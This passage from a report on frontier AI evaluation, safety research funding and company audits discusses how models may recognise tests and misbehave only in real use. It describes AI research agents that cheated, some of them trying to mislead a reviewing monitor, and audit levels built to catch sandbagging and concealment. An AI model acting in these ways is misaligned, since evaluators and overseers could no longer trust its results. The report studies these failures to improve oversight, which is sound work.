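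Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases but never in tests it recognises, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. The evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 0.5 per cent of her runs, a tenth of the true rate. Running more of the same tests would make her estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. She could make the tests more like real use, or look in the chain of thought for signs that the model recognises a test. O'Brien therefore recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to people, standardising outside access, and strengthening safeguards after release in case the tests were wrong. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo depends on such access for its work, but its warning is consistent with the evidence on evaluation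 awareness.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are hard to apply outside the specific settings tested. This gets harder as systems become more complex. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to many interacting agents adds sources of variation to the final result. An evaluator of a hospital's AI assistant would have to consider the model, its tools, the staff who instruct it and perhaps other agents that send it messages.

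Access does not solve these problems by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title.

### Reporting the method

Readers can allow for many of these weaknesses if the report describes them, but often it does not. McCaslin and colleagues consulted experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies to develop STREAM, a checklist published in 2025 of what a developer should disclose about an evaluation in its model report. The first version covers chemical and biological risks, and its items include how the evaluators got the model to perform at its best and what human performance they compared it with. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, but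 all three gave few examples of test questions and little detail about the exact conditions under which the model was tested. Developers have a good reason to withhold questions about weapons, but the number of attempts the model had and the tools it could use are usually much less sensitive.

STREAM says little about the outside evaluator's position. Audit Cards, which Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, would fill that gap. An audit card records who did the evaluation, what it covered, the methods, the evaluators' resources and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Most of the existing reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context such as conflicts of interest or the type of access. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol discloses its agreement and OpenAI's power of approval near the top, where readers can weigh them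 before the result.

Other formats overlap with these. According to AISI, government institutes share a set of principles under which evaluators should describe each test separately, explain how they drew out the model's capabilities, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes adding a layer for interpreting results. The number of formats suggests that people agree on the problem, but all of them are voluntary, and a developer can follow a checklist for the tests that went well and omit the others from its report.

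OpenAI's playbook addresses a different part of the problem, how to design a valid test, and the company offers it as a contribution to emerging standards. OpenAI has relevant experience, and in an account of its external testing it has described outside assessment as a protection against seeing what one expects to see. But a company that helps define a valid test of its own products also gains a say in which unwelcome results count as invalid.

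The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claim, add an independent method, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Usually, a company's own staff first assess what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside assessments can support either stage. The Forum recommends them "where appropriate". If the developer decides what is appropriate, outside assessment works best on questions where the developer already wants help. For example, a developer confident in its biology tests might never invite a specialist who could find errors in them.

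*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* begins instead with the test that is needed. It describes four arrangements: a government can develop the test itself, develop it with a contractor, or fund a third party through a grant, or an AI company can develop it. It then applies nine criteria in two steps to find organisations that are both capable and suitable, considering matters such as conflicts of interest and the information and skills required. A test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon would probably go to a government, since the knowledge needed to mark the answers is secret. A developer might be the most capable author of a test that depends on its training system, but a poor choice to judge whether its own model passes. Having different people write and run the test would ease this conflict, though in practice the two jobs are often hard to separate.

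### What companies did about the findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for evidence that people act on outside evaluations. They collected reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, extracted the findings, and searched for public responses by companies and policymakers.

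| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a qualifying company response | 154 (86.0%) |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 of 211 |
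| Cases of uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical and pointed to a possible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. This standard is sensible because a company cannot easily dismiss it as an outsider's invention. A response had to be specific and proportionate to qualify. The company had to publicly document a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings had such a response.

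The 86 per cent is the share of findings without a documented response, and companies may have acted on some of them. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives break-in instructions when the request is disguised. The developer adds a filter that blocks the disguise but mentions only "improved safeguards" in its next system card. The finding still counts among the 154, even though the flaw is fixed. The developer may have kept quiet to avoid helping attackers, or because three other people and its own staff had reported the same flaw and it saw no reason to credit one of them. Developers had also had little time to document responses to findings from the summer of 2026.

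Some findings may never have reached the company that could act on them. Longpre and Appel (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers have no infrastructure for reporting flaws responsibly. Many researchers therefore report nothing, or tell one developer but not others whose models share the flaw. Longpre and Appel propose a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send it to everyone affected. Such a centre could also record when each company received a report and how it replied, which would make a later count like Casper's much more informative.

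The study could also undercount unfixed hazards. Its dataset could not include findings that a developer kept out of print, and it would count a finding as answered even if the safeguard a company announced did not work. The study therefore cannot show how many hazards remain, but it gives good support to the narrower claim that outsiders can seldom trace a significant finding to a specific fix. This matters because a hospital choosing a model, for example, would usually have no public way to learn whether the developer had fixed a flaw that an evaluator reported last year.

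Policymakers also responded rarely, taking up 19 per cent of the adverse findings in some documented way, with a binding response in only one case. Casper and colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in other industries. Of the conditions in the working test for a settled intermediary, outside evaluation most clearly lacks an obligation on someone to respond.

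### The burden of proof

Some critics reject evaluation regimes altogether. They argue that these regimes put the burden of proof on the public, because companies can carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. Since experts have already warned of catastrophic risks, the critics think a company should have to show that a system is safe before building it. They add that evaluators admit they cannot establish safety, and that testing a model just before release comes too late if the danger arises during development.

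AISI accepts that independent evaluation cannot assure safety. METR describes its evaluations as a way to understand what models can do and to pilot arrangements for outside evaluators. Neither claims to clear a model for release, but when a developer names them in a system card, a reader could easily take that as approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

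A better defence is that laws and company policies, not tests, determine who bears the burden of proof. A drug manufacturer has to show through clinical trials that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If the law required the same of AI developers, they would need evaluations too, and regulators would need people able to check the results. METR's recent proposal is a partial step in this direction. METR asks developers to work with it to produce evidence about incidents inside the company and about whether their own agents could do serious harm without being caught, though developers are free to decline.

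Making developers prove safety would nevertheless require more than current tests can provide. Tests are much better at revealing failures than at ruling them out, so developers would also need other evidence, such as limits on what the system can access and records of what it did after release. For the most dangerous capabilities, they might not be able to meet the standard at all. The critics would accept that result, while those who expect large benefits from the technology would think it sacrifices too much.

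The critics describe present practice fairly accurately. Evaluators outside the companies have to find the hazards, often on terms the companies set. When they do, a government may take notice. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, called for legislation when the results came out and announced an early committee hearing on AI risks. But in the Belfer study, only one of 211 findings had documented uptake that led to binding action, so the public usually has to prove that a hazard exists and gains no right to a remedy by proving it.

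## How safety research is funded, directed and put to use

When an evaluator shows that a model gives break-in instructions if the request is disguised, someone still has to work out how to prevent it. Intermediaries can support this research by setting priorities, distributing funding, supplying people and tools, and helping developers adopt the results. Scientific conferences, foundations, governments and fellowship programmes already do much of this, and developers pay for some of it. But no organisation is clearly responsible for getting a finished method into a developer's model.

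### Setting priorities

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. A committee of eight, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had prepared a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants from universities, companies, governments and civil society commented on it over several rounds. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. Drafting by consensus probably favours topics that nobody strongly objects to over unusual ideas with few supporters.

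A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries and produced a new edition. The edition adds society's resilience to failures and misuse as a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had exposed gaps in prevention. It also stresses research on misuse (especially cyber attacks and sexual abuse imagery), on the safety of models with public weights, and on testing and controlling models that undermine oversight. It does not rank these needs or attach budgets to them, so funders can learn which subjects experts consider urgent but not how much to spend on each.

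Both editions treat third-party testing partly as a research problem. The 2025 edition calls for secure testing infrastructure, and the 2026 edition adds that researchers should study how audit results can reliably inform decisions about risk. The 2026 edition also describes testers as a way for research to reach industry, since they turn new methods into repeatable tests, reports and certification schemes.

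The 2026 edition concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. It describes the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature, and standards and adoption as the main constraint, so another research grant might do little good there.

### Who pays, and on what terms

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, estimated that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes of all kinds between 2018 and 2023. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives annual totals of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected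 $1 billion or more in 2026. These figures include security work and field-building (bringing people into the field), so the amount for research is smaller.

Coefficient Giving negotiates grants individually and encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more compute and higher salaries. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably behave as people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and compute needs. The money can pay for model use and small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution plans no large training runs.

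None of those conditions depends on what Resolution finds, and Resolution says it would also use the money to look for evidence that alignment is hard. In that respect it meets the funding condition for a settled intermediary, but Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. The same foundation recently backed Redwood Research with over $70 million for two years and Epoch AI with $68 million for three, so funding is concentrated in research as well as among evaluators.

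The largest public scheme with published terms is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Researchers could also receive cloud computing, credits for using models and advice from AISI's alignment team. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon.

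OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It told Business Today that its money would not influence which projects the fund selected (*OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university group that had kept a researcher on in the hope of second-round funding would have to find her salary elsewhere.

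Britain also funds research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body for high-risk projects. Its Safeguarded AI programme seeks mathematical guarantees of how an AI system will behave. *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory, formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) and the programme's social side. A current budget for the programme is hard to find.

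Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in 2023. The Meridian Institute ran it independently at first, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains. Meridian then closed and the Forum took over, so an association founded by the four companies now runs a fund whose purposes include independent evaluation of their models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

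| Source | Size | Terms, and any compute |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026, including security and field-building | Individual grants, often with a compute budget |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million per project, plus cloud and model credits; closed |
| Safeguarded AI | No current total found | Grants to research teams; open to applications |
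| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | Two rounds complete; the rest is for narrow projects |
| Schmidt Sciences | $5 million or more for trustworthy AI | Applications closed in May 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 per grant | Credits only, for work on open-weight models |

The Schmidt Sciences figure comes from Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Thinking Machines, itself a developer, offers credits for Tinker, its model-training service, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). More money may come from the OpenAI Foundation, whose *Update on the People-First AI Fund* mentions a commitment of at least $1 billion over a year, but this also covers medical research and jobs.

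A shortage of people to decide where money should go can also delay funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, but that very few people can find and vet projects for them. The post advertises jobs at Coefficient Giving, which is an incentive to stress the shortage. Still, Coefficient Giving also makes the awkward admission that staff time is the main limit on its own work.

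### People and tools

Developers run some of the best-known programs for entering the field. Anthropic's Fellows Program gives researchers funding, mentorship and compute, and fellows usually publish their results, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). OpenAI has started its own fellowship. Fellows may gain access that no foundation could buy, but the developer chooses them, and they probably have less freedom to study subjects that embarrass it. Smaller intermediaries attach fewer conditions but offer less access. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, for example, lets applicants request any combination of a grant, compute and office space in San Francisco or Berlin.

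Researchers also share tools such as Petri, an open-source program that puts a model through staged conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. A small team can use it without writing hundreds of scenarios of its own.

Researchers are still scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic had far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. They built AI agents to do some of the work, and a larger study followed in August 2026.

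### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could train bad behaviour out of small models with public weights. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

1. Four agents survey the published research. Five *automated alignment researchers* (AARs) then work on the failure in parallel.
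2. Each AAR proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
3. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and blocks methods that copy a stronger model or use test data.
4. The AAR trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the AAR posts the result where the other four can read it. The cycle then repeats for up to 48 hours.

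On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

*closed* = (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*).

The AAR tries to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. This stops an AAR from succeeding on the easy tests alone. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly lowers the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

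The AARs made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and generally remained effective in Petri's staged conversations. When Chen and colleagues let AARs optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks.

The comparison with human researchers overstates the AARs' advantage. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method but could not revise it after seeing a result, while the AARs' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AARs closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people. The best AAR method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

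A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an AAR resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitor may have missed other cases, and a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

Running five of the agents (AARs) for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs about $960, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, so even the smallest British public compute grant would cover the training for about 130 such searches. Scoring would take additional GPU time.

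So researchers' time to invent and try fixes may soon matter less for failures that have good tests. But people still have to choose the failures and build the tests. The AARs also relied on what people had already published. In one trial, removing the survey of past research reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although each condition was run only once. Checking the work also takes time. A person who spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 papers would need about 800 hours and cost about $120,000 at the study's rate of pay.

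Compute would matter more for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each trial would be long and expensive. Outsiders also need access to a strong model to act as the researcher, usually on terms that a developer sets, and to the closed model itself to find out whether a fix works there. Anthropic has published the software for running AARs, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on open models. The bottleneck therefore moves only partly to compute and access, and people who can define a failure and judge a fix are still scarce.

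The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. An earlier blog version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title sensibly narrows the claim by adding "well-characterized". Audits can miss serious problems. When Anthropic assessed the behaviour behind its cybersecurity incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. An AAR that trains a model to pass such an audit could raise the model's score without fixing its worst problem.

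### From a paper to a developer's model

It is hard to find a well-documented case in which a frontier developer adopted an outside safety method in production training and someone recorded who made the connection. One published method, from work on refusals, can be traced part of the way. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. AARs working on disguised requests later combined edits to that direction with further safety training. They probably found the method through the literature survey, which other agents had compiled. But they worked on Phi-4-mini, a small model with public weights, and the record does not extend to a frontier developer's production training.

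In a separate experiment closer to production, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, against 72 per cent for the released model. Petri was both the target Sonnet 5 worked towards and the measure of its success, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks. The experiment was also run on a copy, separate from the training that produced the released model. Chen Yueh-Han took part through the Fellows Program, which suggests that developers currently make such links by inviting researchers to work with them.

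Developers adopt some outside methods without an intermediary. In 2023, Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between answers. The next year, Meta reported using it to train Llama 3, including on safety examples. The method was public and inexpensive to run, and it made models more useful in general. Developers have much less reason to adopt a fix that only makes a model safer, and perhaps a little slower or more cautious.

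If a researcher finds a training method that stops a small model from answering disguised requests, a developer would have to repeat her result on its own model, check that the fix did not make the model refuse innocent requests, and test whether it still worked after later training. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of later training, and they warn that fixing one failure can worsen another. An intermediary with secure access could run these checks for many outside researchers and publish which methods worked. Developers could also name the outside work they use in their system cards, which would take very little effort.

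### Three designs

A *focused research organisation* is a non-profit with a full-time team and a limited life, set up to build a particular tool, dataset or method. It suits projects that are too big for a university group and too unprofitable for a company. The team can include engineers and does not have to apply for a new grant every few months. Resolution has a similar scale and intensity, although it expects to keep growing. It also has a small budget for outside research and shared infrastructure.

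A narrow goal is risky in a field that changes this quickly, because a tool that takes four years to build may suit only models nobody uses any more. A large new organisation also adds to the competition for scarce researchers. Resolution pays well above non-profit and academic norms but won't match the shares that developers offer.

When several funders contribute to one pool with its own reviewers, researchers apply once and no contributor can easily steer a grant. OpenAI said it funded the Alignment Project partly because the project already had a process with a stock of expert-reviewed proposals. But each contributor can leave the others to pay, as with the shared test suite, and the British and industry funds both show how soon a pool can run low. The AI Safety Fund's whole budget is about 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed in one month. A pool can also neglect a subject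 that every member supports in principle. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* found no grants for security in the first awards by a $500 million coalition, even though security was one of the coalition's stated themes. A pool would be more dependable if contributions were fixed for several years and no developer controlled its administrator.

The most ambitious design is a public laboratory that trains its own large models. Its researchers could study the weights, the training data and every checkpoint without asking a company, and could publish results that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. Such a laboratory might begin the way Harris and Deb propose for an international AI institution, with philanthropists paying for a prototype without waiting for governments to agree on one. Their institution would coordinate regulation and would not train models.

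The obvious objection is the computing power required, since even repeating GPT-4's training would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about three and a half months. A laboratory that did catch up would add another competitor at the frontier, and its model weights could be stolen. Its findings might not apply to companies' models, which developers train differently. The 2026 Singapore edition puts models with public weights only 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, so outsiders can already study fairly capable models without building any.

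Most of those models come without their training data or checkpoints. A public laboratory could take on the smaller, more affordable job of training mid-sized models, publishing everything about how it made them, and letting outside researchers propose changes to the training. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, already does much of this with its Olmo models, one of which Chen and colleagues used in their study. Such a laboratory could not show whether a fix works on the newest closed models, so it would still need an agreement with a developer to test the most promising fixes on them.

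## What a frontier AI audit examines

Developers usually announce new safeguards, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them. Suppose a system card states that a monitor covers all internal use of a new model. The monitor is a second program that reads the model's instructions and actions and alerts security staff to any attempt to break into a computer system. An evaluator can measure how often the monitor spots such attempts, but test prompts cannot show whether it covers all internal use, because that depends on what happens inside the company.

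### One claim, step by step

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes a standard process for auditing developers. The example below applies the main steps of that process to the monitor, using invented figures.

The auditor first has to make the claim specific enough to be proved false. "Internal use" might mean employees' chats with the model, coding agents that run overnight, or experiments in which researchers load the weights directly onto a cluster. She and the company agree that the claim means every request to the model from any company system between 1 March and 31 May passed through the monitor, unless the head of security had approved an exemption in writing. She also needs a standard for how well the monitor works, because it could cover every request and still perform badly. That standard can come from the law, accepted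 good practice or the company's own policy, which here requires the monitor to catch 90 per cent of staged attacks.

A contract sets the scope of the audit, including which model versions, data centres and dates the auditor will examine and what she will leave out. The paper recommends writing down the tests, and what would count as failure, before anyone sees a result. The auditor should still be free to widen the scope if she finds something unexpected.

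The auditor collects a list of every job that ran the model, the monitor's logs, records of how the company used its chips, and all exemptions. Managers sign a *written representation*, a formal statement that the list is complete. The auditor also interviews staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

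Next she draws 300 jobs at random from the list and finds all of them in the monitor's logs. If 1 per cent of the listed jobs had bypassed the monitor, she would have had a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this check covers only jobs on the list. The listed jobs add up to 940,000 GPU-hours, while the chip records show that the model ran for 1 million. A research team used the other 60,000, loading the weights directly with no monitor and no exemption. She also stages 50 attacks through the monitored routes, and the monitor catches 46. That meets the company's standard, although a monitor that catches only 85 per cent of attacks on average would catch at least 46 of 50 about one time in nine.

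In the auditor's opinion, the claim was wrong because the monitor covered only 94 per cent of the model's computing time, but the monitor did meet the company's standard in a small sample. According to the paper, if the company had refused without good reason to show her the chip records, she should have held the refusal against it.

Before the auditor finishes the report, the company can correct factual errors and put its objections on record. The report states the scope, the exclusions, the depth of the audit, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, and what the company should fix. The board gets the full text, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The paper also allows companies to fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but a summary that described only the repaired system would hide that the original claim was false. Readers need to know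 that when they judge the company's next claim.

Finally, she checks that the research team now uses the monitor. Her conclusion should lapse if the underlying facts change, for example if the company gives employees a new way to run the model. The paper suggests reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, holding extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and using software to monitor settings that can change daily.

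### Why the company is the object

If the auditor had examined only the version that customers use, she might have found nothing wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of mistake an *abstraction error*, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part that does not represent it. The paper describes four ways of making one.

One error is *portfolio blindness*, in which the auditor examines a well-controlled product and misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company, such as a research version or one with fewer restrictions for a particular customer. A second is *configuration drift*, in which the model stays the same but someone gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so the audit no longer describes the system in use. A third is to assume that a system is safe because each part is safe. For example, a model may refuse to plan a break-in but help with each step in a separate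 conversation. The fourth is a *boundary mismatch*, in which a company guards its public product well but doesn't secure its weights properly, so someone who stole them could bypass every safeguard the auditor checked. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

The paper therefore asks lead auditors to consider the models and surrounding software, the computing hardware, and the company's governance together. In the example, the hardware records exposed a gap that tests of the model could not have found. Governance records and interviews would help show whether the gap was an oversight or normal practice.

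This is a good argument for looking at the whole company, but there is still no standard way to combine test scores, chip records and interviews into one judgement of a company's risk. The paper calls for research on this. It also found no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

### Four kinds of risk

The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- *Intentional misuse* means that someone uses the system to do harm, for example to carry out fraud or develop a biological weapon.
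- *Unintended behaviour* ranges from an agent that permanently deletes important files to a system that resists human control.
- *Information security* concerns the theft of weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of the models.
- *Emergent social phenomena* are harms that arise between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm.

The paper compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is only modest support, since past incidents cannot show whether the list covers harms that have not happened yet.

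Auditors would have far more standards to check companies against for some of these risks than for others. The company policies reviewed fully covered only information security. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI do not cover emergent social harms, and the EU's code of practice covers them only in part. The audits would not cover slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

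The paper's examples do not include discrimination, although a model that helps screen job applicants could affect many people. In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Frontier audits would at least need to be combined with checks on how particular employers, lenders and hospitals use the models.

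### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much the auditor verifies rather than takes on trust. A high grade does not mean that the company is safe, since a thorough audit could find that its safeguards are poor.

An AAL-1 audit gives *limited assurance*. The auditor gets API access to several versions of the model, including their chains of thought, and a small amount of internal information. She can switch the model's filters on and off, runs her own tests, and interviews a few key staff. This lets her find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and basic failures in the safeguards. In the example, she could confirm that the monitor works and that company policy applies it to all internal use. She would probably not learn about the research team, because at this level she accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The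 paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first audits at this level. METR saw the unredacted version of a relevant document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

For *moderate assurance*, or AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has checked herself. She has grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training and testing logs, computing records, details of past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. She repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for sandbagging, and uses statistical methods to check that the model she has is the one in use. She can detect sloppiness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas she examines. She would find the research team if its jobs appeared in the records she sampled, but could miss it if it used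 a cluster she had not been told about, because she still assumes the company is not actively deceiving her.

AAL-3, *high assurance*, puts everything the company does in scope by default. Auditors have white-box access to all models, can examine any system or decision, and read relevant internal messages. They review major training runs and releases as the company decides on them, while software monitors the models and chip use for changes. They should catch most concealment, including any major secret training run, but could still miss deception involving tampering with the monitoring software, collusion between several parties, or compromised chips.

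*Very high assurance*, or AAL-4, is meant to withstand cheating by a determined company with ample resources. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and the hardware keeps logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors also take apart sample chips to look for tampering. An audit at this level could detect fairly small secret training runs, but it might miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need audits this deep to verify an agreement on AI safety.

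| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 | Pilots only |
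| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 | Research, then pilots |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain, and the 2027 dates depended on heavy investment starting soon. It suggests that "the most advanced developers" could mean companies that in the previous year had released or built a system within three months of the state of the art.

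The two highest levels are hard to reach mainly because auditors must show they have seen everything that matters. Someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Large training runs are easier to detect because they use many chips for a long time. A proposed device called a *data diode* would let information out of a data centre but not in. It could continuously report whether the machines were still running an approved model, without giving an attacker a way to send them commands.

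### AVERI's part

Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, in 2025. AVERI launched publicly with the paper in January 2026. It mainly tries to create the conditions for audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself. Brundage was less firm in *The Launch of AVERI*, where he wrote that "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly" but that AVERI planned some pilot audits.

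The two accounts are compatible if the pilots are meant to develop methods and AVERI leaves routine work to others. Its staff also write standards, advise on policy and build tools. One of them, Sean McGregor, helped create BenchRisk, which assesses the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it to assess a developer's confidential tests and publish the result without revealing the questions.

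Kahn reported that at launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. Brundage names Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company among the donors, and says no donor provides a majority of the funding. AVERI accepts API credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines had offered credits by the launch.

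The policy keeps developers from paying AVERI's salaries, but some of AVERI's money comes from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage believes these donors want more scrutiny of their employers, but they may also own shares in those companies. Other donors would benefit if audits became common. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. None of this gives AVERI an obvious reason to favour a particular developer, but there is reason to seek support from other sources for its claims about how useful audits would be.

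### Who could do the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that in January 2026 only a few hundred people worked full-time on testing frontier AI for safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. It put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Most of these people evaluate models, and fewer will know how to trace a company's computing records or question its managers.

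If each person costs $250,000 a year, the $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would pay for four person-years of work. Twenty such audits a year would occupy 80 people, a large share of a field whose members already have other jobs. Chiodo's standard would require even more people. He told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

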